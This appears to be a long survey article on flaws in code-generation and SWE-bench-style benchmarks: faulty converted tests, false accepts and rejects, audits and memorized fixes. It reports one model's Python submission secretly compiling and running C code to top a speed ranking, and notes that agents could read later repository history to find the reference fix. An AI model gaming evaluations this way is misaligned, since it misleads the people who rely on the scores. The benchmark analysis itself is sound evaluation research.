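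For MultiPL-E (2022), Cassano and colleagues instead wrote a small converter for each of 18 languages. Most of HumanEval's tests call a function with fixed values and compare the result with another fixed value, so the converter only has to translate numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, not the body of a function. Adding a language therefore takes little work, but the items have no reference solution in the new language, so faulty tests can't be caught in the usual way, by running the reference on them.

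### How one test goes wrong

Here is a Python function that returns the sum and the mean of a list in a dictionary, with one test:

```
def stats(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    return {"sum": total, "mean": total / len(numbers)}

assert stats([2000000000, 2000000000, 1]) == {
    "sum": 4000000001, "mean": 1333333333.6666667}
```

Unlike Python, C++ and Java require the programmer to declare that the sum is a whole number and the mean a decimal. A C++ dictionary also normally holds values of a single type, so one programmer might store both values as decimals, while another might return an object with two fields. If the prompt doesn't say which to use, the converted test will fit one version and won't compile with the other. Java can store both kinds of number in a dictionary of general objects, but then it treats 4 and 4.0 as different, while Python treats them as equal.

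Java's `int` has the same upper limit as C++'s, 2,147,483,647. The three inputs fit, but their sum doesn't, and Java gives −294,967,295 without warning. The test above would expose this mistake. But if the benchmark's makers compute the expected outputs by running a Java reference with the same flaw, −294,967,295 becomes the accepted answer and correct programs fail. Tests with only small inputs would not reveal the overflow.

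Comparing decimals exactly makes some correct programs fail here, as it did in the TransCoder test set. For example, a program that divides the numbers by three before adding them gets a mean of 1333333333.6666665 and fails the test.

Python keeps dictionary entries in the order the program added them, so it prints the sum first. The standard C++ `map` sorts them by name, so the mean comes first. The order doesn't matter if the test compares dictionaries, but it does if the converter turns both results into text first.

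### From functions to classes

A class combines data with the functions that work on it, called methods. *ClassEval-T* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests the translation of whole classes. It builds on ClassEval, a set of 100 hand-written Python classes for practical tasks such as registering students or calculating areas.

Two pairs of researchers translated the classes and their tests line by line, one pair into Java and the other into C++. In each pair, one person wrote the translation and the other checked and ran it. When they disagreed, a fifth researcher helped them decide. The work took 360 hours, or nearly four hours for each class they kept. A colleague's check is a weaker safeguard than G-TransEval's pairs of independent authors, but these classes average 67 lines, compared with 14 for G-TransEval's programs.

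The team's rules, set in advance, turn whole numbers into `int` and decimals into `double`, so a translation of `stats` that followed them would overflow. A Python variable that holds values of different types becomes `Object` in Java and `auto` in C++. Using `auto` works only in simple cases, because the compiler chooses the variable's type once and it can't change later.

Python's built-in libraries, such as the math library, have direct counterparts in Java and C++. For third-party libraries, the translators searched programming forums and asked ChatGPT for the smallest set of libraries that would do the same job. They dropped six classes that used libraries, such as NLTK (for processing language) and PyPDF2 (for PDF files), with no Java or C++ version, which left 94 classes.

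ClassEval-T rewrote the tests for JUnit in Java and GoogleTest in C++. Both frameworks have commands for comparing values and for preparing and cleaning up each test, much like Python's `unittest`, so the tests could keep their structure. Each class has 33.8 tests on average, covering 99.7% of statements and 98.2% of branches. The paper gives the same coverage figures for the original ClassEval, so they probably describe only the Python version.

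These are the average scores of eight models from 2023 and 2024 when they translated a whole class at once:

| Direction | Methods correct | Whole classes correct |
|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python | 53.7% | 32.4% |
| Java to Python | 48.9% | 23.4% |
| C++ to Java | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Python to C++ | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Java to C++ | 14.0% | 12.6% |
| Python to Java | 13.8% | 12.3% |

Almost all scores were above 60% on the single functions of the repaired TransCoder set. Xue and colleagues report that the models' scores for methods were 51% to 79% lower on ClassEval-T. These falls seem to be relative, because the paper also reports that half of the results fell by more than 80%. If that meant percentage points, half of the final scores would have to be below 20%, and fewer than half were.

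The average class has about four methods. In Python, the models got about half of the methods right but far fewer complete classes, as expected if many mistakes affect only one method. In Java and C++, the method and class scores are almost equal, probably because a single error anywhere in a class can stop it from compiling, which makes all its methods fail. Only 45% of translations from Python to C++ compiled, compared with 93% from C++ to Python.

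Even if a class compiles, the tests may not compile with it. As on G-TransEval, the prompt didn't specify the names and types that the tests expect. One reported failure is a Java translation that used `HashMap<Object, Integer>` where `HashMap<String, Integer>` was expected. Some Java and C++ failures may therefore be false rejects.

ClassEval-T attributes the higher Python scores to the large amount of Python in the models' training data. Python's flexible types probably matter too. When DeepSeek-V3 translated into Python, 88% of its errors were programs that ran but did the wrong thing. In its C++ and Java translations, about a third of the errors were syntax errors, a category that includes wrong types, and nearly a third were misused functions and variables. Contamination could also have raised the Python scores, because the Python classes were already public while the Java and C++ versions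 were new. No translation matched its reference exactly, which rules out word-for-word copying but not partial memorization.

Unlike single functions, classes also require the models to keep method names consistent. When the models translated each method separately without seeing the rest of the class, they sometimes defined a method under one name and called it by another. The three largest models did best when they translated the whole class at once.

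### From built-in to third-party libraries

Only 19% of the methods in ClassEval-T depend on libraries. For *TransLibEval*, a team that included many of the same researchers wrote new Python tasks that all use third-party libraries. They chose 53 libraries by download count, including NumPy for calculations and Requests for web access, and wrote four tasks for each. One engineer wrote the programs and tests and another reviewed them, which took 300 hours.

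Each task is a class with one method, which takes and returns only simple values such as numbers, strings and booleans. This avoids many of the problems with `stats`, because the tests never have to compare dictionaries or a library's own data structures.

Translation into Java and C++ took another 200 hours, with the same division of work and rules as for ClassEval-T. Most disagreements were about types, the choice of library, and whether a converted test was equivalent to the original. The lead engineer had the final say, but the team still couldn't agree on 12 tasks and dropped them, leaving 200. For example, the language-processing library spaCy has no Java or C++ equivalent, and TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, works quite differently in the three languages. The paper describes the benchmark as covering 200 libraries, but that seems to be the number of tasks. At four tasks per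 library, there would be about 50 Python libraries.

Which libraries count as equivalent is partly a matter of judgment. Xue and colleagues dropped classes that used NLTK, while *TransLibEval* includes NLTK tasks. Its example libraries for natural language processing include Stanford CoreNLP for Java and Crypto++ for C++, but Crypto++ is an encryption library. Unless this is a mistake, the C++ programs must do most of the language processing without a suitable library.

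Every item has five tests, which cover normal inputs, special cases, error handling, inputs of the wrong type and limited resources. The wrong-type tests are especially hard to convert to other languages. A Python test can pass a string to a function that expects a number and check that the function reports an error, but a direct copy in Java or C++ wouldn't compile.

Seven models scored 32% on average, from 13.5% when translating from Python to Java to 60.5% from C++ to Python. GPT-4o was best, with 42.7%. (CodeLlama and the smaller Llama 3 model have identical results from Java to Python, which looks like a copying error.)

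The paper says that scores fell by 61% on average compared with the repaired TransCoder set, whose functions need no third-party libraries. The average on the older set would be about 93% if this means percentage points, or about 83% if it means a relative fall. Percentage points fit better, because a relative fall would put the older set's Python-to-C++ average at only 61%, and almost all scores on that set were above 78%. Libraries may not be the only cause, since the new programs average 41 lines and the older ones 12.

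About 80% of GPT-4o's errors concerned third-party libraries. For example, it kept Python libraries in Java programs or called a function that does something else. Some of these errors may again be false rejects, because a program won't compile if it uses a suitable library that the test environment doesn't have. Listing the available libraries in the prompt would remove this problem.

### Writing the solution before the problem

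Both of these benchmarks took hundreds of hours of skilled work and have at most 200 items. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCodeBench*, had language models do the writing instead, and produced 3,920 code generation items in 20 languages. They work in this order:

1. A model from DeepSeek turns a piece of code from GitHub into a self-contained solution. It also writes a few simple test inputs and at least seven more that include special cases.
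2. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs.
3. The model combines the inputs and outputs into tests.
4. The model reads the solution and the tests and writes a problem that fits them, with the simple tests as examples.

The model never has to work out the expected outputs itself, which it would often get wrong for hard problems. This order also means that an item can be consistent even if the model's code has a bug. Suppose the model writes a function that should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller. The sandbox records the smaller numbers as the expected outputs. If the model then describes a function that returns the smaller number, the description still matches the tests. The bigger danger is that the description leaves out something the tests require.

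The team used this method for six languages. For the other 14, they had a model translate unused problems, solutions and tests, for instance from Python to R or Java to Kotlin. This can bring back the conversion errors described above. In one of the paper's examples, a test for adding two numbers uses the input 99999999999999999. R stores ordinary numbers to about 16 digits, so it rounds this input to 100000000000000000. The converted test would accept an answer that is off by one.

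Each language has between 184 and 200 items. To remove easy items, Chou and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a moderately capable model, try every problem ten times. They dropped the problems it solved every time, which were 25.1% of those in Python. Problems it solved six to nine times count as easy, those it solved one to five times as medium, and those it never solved as hard. The benchmark balances languages but not difficulty, since 62% of the final items are hard.

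Another DeepSeek model removed items whose tests didn't match the problem. The team then sampled the remaining items by topic to cover a wide range of programming tasks.

Human annotators checked items in the six original languages and judged 87.6% of them correct, with rates from 83.5% in Python to 93.3% in Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete description, which causes false rejects. For example, some tests use a function name that the problem never mentions, or expect a particular message for invalid input.

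The true error rate may be higher. The annotators worked from an analysis by DeepSeek-R1, which had already approved the items, so they may have missed some of the faults it missed. They also didn't look for gaps in the tests, so their figure doesn't cover false accepts. They didn't check the 14 translated languages, where translation adds another source of errors.

### Why removing easy items keeps faulty ones

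If an item's tests reject every correct program, no model will solve it, so a filter that removes easy items will always keep it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate items are faulty in this way, and the filter removes 250 sound items. The faulty share rises from 10% to 13% (100 of 750). A stricter filter raises it further. If it kept only the 400 items that the model never solved, 25% would be faulty.

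Chou and colleagues tested five models at three stages of the process, using a sample of 3,600 items. They wanted to see whether the process favored DeepSeek's models, but the results also show the effect of faulty items:

| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy items | After also removing mismatched items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
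| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

All five scores rose in the last step. If no model had solved any of the mismatched items, we could calculate the share of items that were mismatched from each model's rise. That share would be 1 − 31.6/38.7, or 18%, using Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, and 19% to 22% using the other models' scores. These estimates are close together, which suggests that most of the mismatched items were almost impossible to solve.

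By the same reasoning, if the first step removed only items that all five models solve, it removed 25% to 29% of the sample. Mismatched items would then have made up about 14% of the sample before that step and 20% after it.

The manual check showed that the second filter missed some faulty items. If 12.4% of the items across all 20 languages are faulty, and all of them are in the hard category, then a fifth of the hard items are faulty.

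Claude Opus 4.1, the best model the team tested in 2025, solved 55.4% of the items. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp checked the 1,745 items that Claude Opus 4.1 failed and flagged 538 (31%) as faulty. Excluding those items would raise Claude's score to 64.3%. That is probably slightly too high, because the check covered only failures, so any faulty items that Claude passed still count.

Filtering with one model also distorts comparisons between languages. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is weak in less common languages, so it failed many problems in those languages that are easy for better models, and these problems stayed in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 86.9% in Elixir, a fairly rare language, and 42.3% in Python, but this doesn't mean that it is better at Elixir.

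The filter removes problems that one model solves reliably, so it can also lower the scores of models with similar strengths more than those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 lost 21.4 points in the first step and fell behind o3, which lost 18.3. Chou and colleagues chose a DeepSeek model as the filter to offset any advantage that DeepSeek's models might have on problems written by one of them. They think the remaining bias is minimal. That may be right, but a comparison of five models is weak evidence, and a filter that combined models from several companies would be safer.

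One way to remove faulty items is to keep only problems that some model has solved, as Gong and colleagues did for translation. AutoCodeBench-Lite, a smaller version of AutoCodeBench, excludes problems with fewer than two successful attempts across all the models tested and keeps the 1,586 of the rest that models solved least often. But this filter also removes sound problems that were too hard for every model at the time, so a better model released later gets no credit for solving them.

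### One input file for seven languages

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, November 2026) ranks models by the speed, memory use and energy use of their correct programs. One part of the benchmark consists of 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages, with 33 problems from each of the site's three difficulty levels.

Programs in all seven languages get their inputs and expected outputs from the same file, so most of the test data doesn't have to be converted. A small program in each language, called a harness, turns the inputs into that language's types, runs the solution and puts the output into a standard form. The comparison ignores order when several orders are correct. For a function like `stats`, this would handle dictionary order, but somebody would still have to choose the types.

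Some inputs, such as a series of operations on an object, need their own code in each language. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote this code one test at a time, along with the harnesses and a reference solution in each language. The team then ran programs with known verdicts from LeetCode's online judge, including correct solutions and failed attempts by two older models. If a test gave a different verdict from LeetCode, they had it rewritten until all the verdicts agreed. The new reference solutions also had to pass every test.

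Checking the tests against known failures is better than only running a reference solution, because it can reveal false accepts as well as false rejects. But weak models' mistakes tend to be easier to catch, as on HumanEval+, so these failures may not reveal tests that miss subtler mistakes. Rua and colleagues took all the verdicts they report for these problems from LeetCode, so errors in their tests can't affect the pass rates. Running the converted tests on all 9,009 programs in the study and comparing the verdicts with LeetCode's would be a much better check.

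The 13 models, most of them from 2026, passed between 88.5% and 99.7% of the LeetCode tasks. Language made little difference. LeetCode rejected 2.6% of programs in TypeScript and 4.2% in C++. In 89.7% of cases, a model got the same verdict on a problem in all seven languages. I calculate that this would happen about 81% of the time if each model failed at its own average rate, independently in each language. So a model that fails a problem in one language is more likely to fail it in others, but most of the agreement comes from the high pass rates.

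The gap between languages was far larger on ClassEval-T. Newer models and different tasks probably explain much of the change, but the prompts may matter too. Rua and colleagues' prompts specify the function's name and types in each language, so the models don't have to infer the interface the tests use.

The other part of the benchmark has ten longer programs. The team checks these by comparing a program's output on a small input with that of a C++ reference, and for two of the ten it allows decimals to differ by 0.000001. Two planetary simulations by Grok 4.6 passed this check although they put Jupiter in the wrong place. The error in the system's energy was only 0.00000007 at the start but grew to 0.0000014 after 15 million steps. The team found this by rerunning all 735 accepted programs at full size, and the other 733 were correct. A full-size run can also reveal integer overflow that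 small inputs don't trigger.

Comparing outputs doesn't show whether a program does its work in the required language. One Python program by Claude Opus 5.5 compiled and ran C code instead, which made it 64 times faster than the next-fastest solution. Rua and colleagues exclude it from the speed rankings but still count it as correct.

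## SWE-bench Verified: expert review and its limits

*SWE-bench* uses tests that software developers wrote for their own code, whereas most of the benchmarks so far use tests that their makers wrote or generated to grade other people's programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. A model gets the text of an issue and the whole project as it was before the developers addressed it, and must write a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue.

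In 2024 OpenAI had experts screen SWE-bench for faulty items and published 500 of those that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard part of new model announcements, but later checks found many faults the experts had missed.

### From a resolved issue to an item

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project. They kept those that the project's maintainers had accepted and merged, that resolved an issue and that edited the project's tests. They then separated the test edits in each pull request from the other edits, and used the other edits as the reference solution.

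They then added the test edits to the old version of the project and ran the tests twice, first without the reference solution and then with it. Suppose a project contains the version of `larger` that compares squares, and a user reports that `larger(-5, 2)` returns −5. The results might look like this:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `larger(-5, 2)` equals 2 | Fails | Passes | Shows that the patch resolves the issue |
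| `larger(5, 2)` equals 5 | Passes | Passes | Shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else |

SWE-bench kept only the 2,294 items in which the reference fix made at least one failing test pass. A model's patch has to make those failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. The median item has 51 tests that already passed, but 60% of items have only one failing test, so a single test often decides whether a patch resolves the issue. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

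The developers wrote the tests knowing their own fix, but the model sees neither the fix nor the tests. If the fix adds a function and the tests call it by name, a model can pass only by choosing the same name. Jimenez and colleagues therefore aimed to exclude items whose tests use a function or class that the fix introduces.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's makers looked for such faults. They had 93 developers with Python experience check 1,699 randomly chosen items, three developers per item. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had labeled.

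The developers answered two main questions, and had to explain each answer in writing. Is the issue clear enough for a meaningful attempt at a solution? And would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define the labels roughly as follows:

| Label | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | Accept every correct solution |
| 1 | Leaves some blanks, but has a sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, but may reject unusual ones |
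| 2 | Vague, so it is unclear what would count as a solution | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or about something else |

One of OpenAI's examples, scikit-learn-14520, gets a 2 for its description and a 3 for its tests. A user points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they are missing something. The test passes only if the function warns, in the developers' exact words, that the setting is deprecated and will lose support in version 0.24, so an engineer who made the setting work instead would fail.

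For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels. It removed an item if either result was 2 or 3, or if a developer had reported another major problem. One objection was enough, so the review probably removed many sound items too. If each developer wrongly objected to 15% of sound items, independently of the others, the three would remove 39% of them. OpenAI accepted this loss to have more confidence in the remaining items.

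The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the review removed 68.3% in total. At least 31.1% must therefore have had both problems, so most items with unclear descriptions also had unfair tests. From the roughly 539 items that remained, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take over an hour to solve, then randomly sampled the others to reach 500.

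GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. Part of the rise could come from an easier mix of items, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within difficulty categories, which would not have happened if the only change had been removing hard items.

The review had two gaps. Items with label 1 could stay in the benchmark, even though the label means that some correct solutions may fail. And OpenAI asked developers whether the tests reject correct solutions, but not whether they accept wrong ones. Developers could mention tests that accept wrong solutions under "other issues", but they didn't have to look for them.

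### Repair time as a measure of difficulty

The developers also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to fix each issue, after a few hours of getting to know the project. These estimates serve as difficulty categories. The table shows the number of items and three models' scores from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard. The average number of lines that the reference solution changes comes from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

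| Estimated time | Items | Lines changed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 | 48% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 14% | 26% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | | 0% | 33% | 100% |

OpenAI gives a slightly different count for the easiest category, 196. The categories predicted the results of 2025 models well, except for the last category, where a single item changes the score by 33 percentage points. Difficulty category makes much less difference to the results of the best 2026 models. One version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the quickest items and all 45 that take over an hour.

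Only 9% of the 500 items take more than an hour, compared with 22% of the 1,699. If OpenAI kept every long item that passed the review, only about 12% of the long ones passed, compared with 37% of the shorter ones, probably because a larger change gives developers more chances to add something the issue doesn't mention. Removing faulty items therefore made the benchmark easier. In AutoCodeBench, removing easy items instead raised the share of faulty ones.

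The time estimates are rough. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix six of the items. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes but took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, according to Brand and Denain. It is unclear how well the engineers knew the projects.

OpenAI did not balance the items by project. Nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and five of the twelve projects supply over 80%. A model that knows Django well therefore has a large advantage.

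### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the false accepts that the review had not covered. EvalPlus could make new tests for HumanEval by slightly changing the inputs, but a test for a large project also needs to be in the right file, with the right imports and setup.

UTBoost therefore has GPT-4o first find a suitable place for new tests. The model gets the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files, and picks three files where a new test might belong. It narrows the choice to a function or class and then to particular lines. Finally, it writes new tests using the surrounding code as context. The team sampled 61 answers at this last step, most with a lot of randomness to produce a wide variety of tests.

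UTBoost then runs the new tests on the reference solution and on patches that passed the original tests. These patches come from coding agents, which are models that can read files and run commands. If a patch and the reference get different results, the patch may be wrong or the new test may be unfair. Two of the researchers, each with four years' experience in software testing, examined these cases by hand and had to agree on whether the original tests were inadequate.

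The item seaborn-3010 requires a plotting library to fit a curve to data with missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately. If x is [1, –, 3] and y is [2, –, 6], both lists shrink to two values and the patch works. The original test only covers this case, where both lists have missing values. If y is [2, 4, 6] instead, x has two values left and y has three, and the patch stops with an error. UTBoost added a test in which only one list has a missing value.

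The new tests showed that 26 of the 500 items had inadequate tests. For these items, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found errors in the script that reads the test results. Django's log sometimes splits one test over two lines, and the script then recorded a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Correcting such errors changed the test lists for 271 items and exposed 79 wrong patches. The two repairs exposed 169 wrong patches in total, so two were probably exposed by both.

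Of the 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard that had published their patches, 11 changed rank. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. Second-place devlo lost three and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, so the two tied for first. On average, an agent lost fewer than four patches, or about 0.75 percentage points. Many adjacent agents were less than a point apart, so even small corrections could change the order.

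UTBoost probably missed many wrong patches, and other methods have found more. UTBoost could test only the 82% of items that at least one agent had solved, and a patch could still contain a mistake that none of GPT-4o's tests covered.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. They also had a language model write tests to find differences between the patches and the reference solutions. About 30% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference, but when they checked 77 of these by hand, only 29% were certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which raises scores by about 6 points.

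*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as UTBoost, reports an even higher figure. It used GPT-5 to write tests for code near the fix that existing tests had not reached, then to write wrong patches that passed the tests, and more tests to catch them. This is a form of mutation testing in which a language model writes the faults. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (20%) from the top 30 agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

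Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The team checked all 500 items, found that the new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the reference solution, and relaxed those tests. Excluding those 53 items would lower the share of rejected patches to 15%.

The project's main example may have a similar fault. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a non-string password, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so the test may add a requirement instead of exposing a mistake.

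A patch can also pass every reasonable test and still not be good enough for the project. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers can reject working code, for instance because it is hard to read, so this figure is not an estimate of false accepts. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would.

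### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team checked every issue they reported.

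| Fault | Share of the 138 items | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check behavior that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The tests for pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user wants the diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it:

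```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops at this line and runs none of the tests in the file. The name doesn't appear in the issue, and a correct solution doesn't need it. Jimenez and colleagues' rule about new functions should have excluded this item. The developers' 2024 instructions also included a warning about tests that rely on new function names, but the item still passed the review.

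The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. In the mathematics library SymPy, `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description reports one bug, that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` leaves out the solution 0. Zero is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

But the pull request resolved three issues, and the tests cover all of them. One of its changes made the function work when p isn't prime. For example, the function should find that x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 if x is 1, 3, 5 or 7. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two issues.

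### From 138 items to all 500

The 82 flawed items make up 16% of the benchmark. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 items would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose the 138 items for being hard to solve, and unfair tests make an item hard to solve.

The 16% is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 items. But o3 solved those items consistently, so their tests accept at least the kind of solution that o3 writes. Any correct solutions those tests reject are probably less common ones.

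Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the items were faulty. They found 85 items that none of five leading agents had solved, checked 40 of them and judged 14 to be faulty. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by also applying it to items that only one or two agents had solved. OpenAI's audit covered more items and used more reviewers for each.

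Surprisingly many flawed items passed the 2024 review. If 16% of the roughly 539 items it kept were flawed, 88 flawed items passed. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 items it removed were flawed too, about 7% of the flawed items got past all three developers. If the developers' mistakes were independent, each would have had to miss about 41% of the flawed items.

It seems more likely that the reviewers tended to miss the same flaws, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes. Some reviewers may also have noticed a flaw but given it label 1. The engineers in 2026 had an easier job because they reviewed only items that a strong model had trouble solving.

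An audit of failures finds false rejects but misses false accepts. If every patch o3 writes for an item is wrong but weak tests accept them all, the item counts as solved and the auditors never see it. UTBoost checks only patches that passed, so it can't find tests that reject every correct patch. An item can have both faults, so UTBoost's 26 items and the audit's 82 together make up 16% to 22% of the benchmark.

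Some failures come from the computing environment rather than the patch or the tests' requirements. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that its own test runs leave out 16 items that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because their tests need internet access.

### Memorized fixes

If the tests for the 82 flawed items rejected every correct patch, a perfect model would score 83.6%, by the formula for false accepts and false rejects. The best score in February 2026, 80.9%, was just below that limit. But on 1 September, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's leaderboard with 97.0%. It failed 15 items, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible". Either many of the flaws are less serious than OpenAI thought, or the model knew or guessed details that the descriptions leave out.

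Several models had seen some of the items in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of the reference solution or the description for some items. Gemini wrote a fix to Django's username rules, including the correct line numbers, when given only the item's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, but a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many items each model had memorized.

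In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this with other models. They revealed each description bit by bit and had experts judge whether a model's answers contained details it had not yet been given. Every model recalled something specific, such as the file to change, for more than 65% of the items, and part of the patch or tests for more than 18%.

They also disguised the projects, mainly by renaming files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. With the full disguise, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. They fell most on 300 items that the team had chosen for showing the strongest signs of memorization.

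The disguise might simply make the items harder, so Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 items newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score stayed at 17.3%, but this is weak evidence because the model solved only 19 of these items. On SWE-bench Verified its score fell by about a quarter, and the same relative fall here would have meant solving only four or five fewer items. The disguise also removes the benefit of knowing a project well, which is a useful programming skill and different from having memorized a fix.

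A memorized solution helps most when the tests require something that the description leaves out. A strong model can often solve a clearly described item without having seen it before, but it can't reliably guess an arbitrary name. In django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model solved this item and 30 others that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

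The effect on scores can be large. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 95% of the 418 other items, but one has seen the fixes and solves 70 of the 82 flawed items, while the other solves 10. Their overall scores would be 93% and 81%.

A model may also find the fix without having memorized it. Projects on GitHub come with a history of their changes, and if the copy a model works on contains later changes, the model can look up the developers' solution. Epoch AI therefore deletes the later history and blocks internet access.

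Anthropic looks for items its models may have memorized and leaves them out of its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but an audit OpenAI published in July found broken items there too.

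## SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode: tests that ask for more or less than the task

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified require a function name or an error message that the task description never mentions. In September 2025, the data company Scale AI published SWE-Bench Pro, which it designed to avoid this problem by telling the model what the tests require. But less than a year later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public items were broken.

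### Descriptions written to match the tests

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 items from 41 projects. The public set has 731 items from 11 open-source projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI keeps another 858 secret for later checks, and the remaining 276 come from startups' private code.

SWE-Bench Pro's items are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 reference solutions change only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded such small changes, and their reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. They also limited each project to 100 items, so that none dominates as Django does in SWE-bench Verified. To reduce memorization, they chose open-source projects whose licenses require modified versions to stay open source. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code, but it is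 still on the public internet.

Each item comes from two consecutive versions of a project, and people wrote a description of the change between them. The description starts with a problem statement that reads like a GitHub issue. A list of requirements adds details that the tests check, such as the exact wording of an error message. Where necessary, an interface section gives the names and parameters of new functions. For example, one item asks for Google Books as a new data source for Open Library, an online book catalog. Its requirements include the new function's name, `stage_from_google_books`.

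With these additions, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public items, compared with 8.4% when given only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject correct solutions when the model hasn't been given the names the tests use. That probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also make the task itself easier by specifying which files to change and what to do there.

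OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best score on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point exaggerates the rise, because it matches GPT-5's score at medium effort in a run where Deng and colleagues capped the cost of each attempt at $2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% in that run but 42.7% in their main results, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 43.6%.

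### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI began its July audit with an automated filter that checked the descriptions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 of the 731 public items as suspicious. The flagged items then went through two separate reviews.

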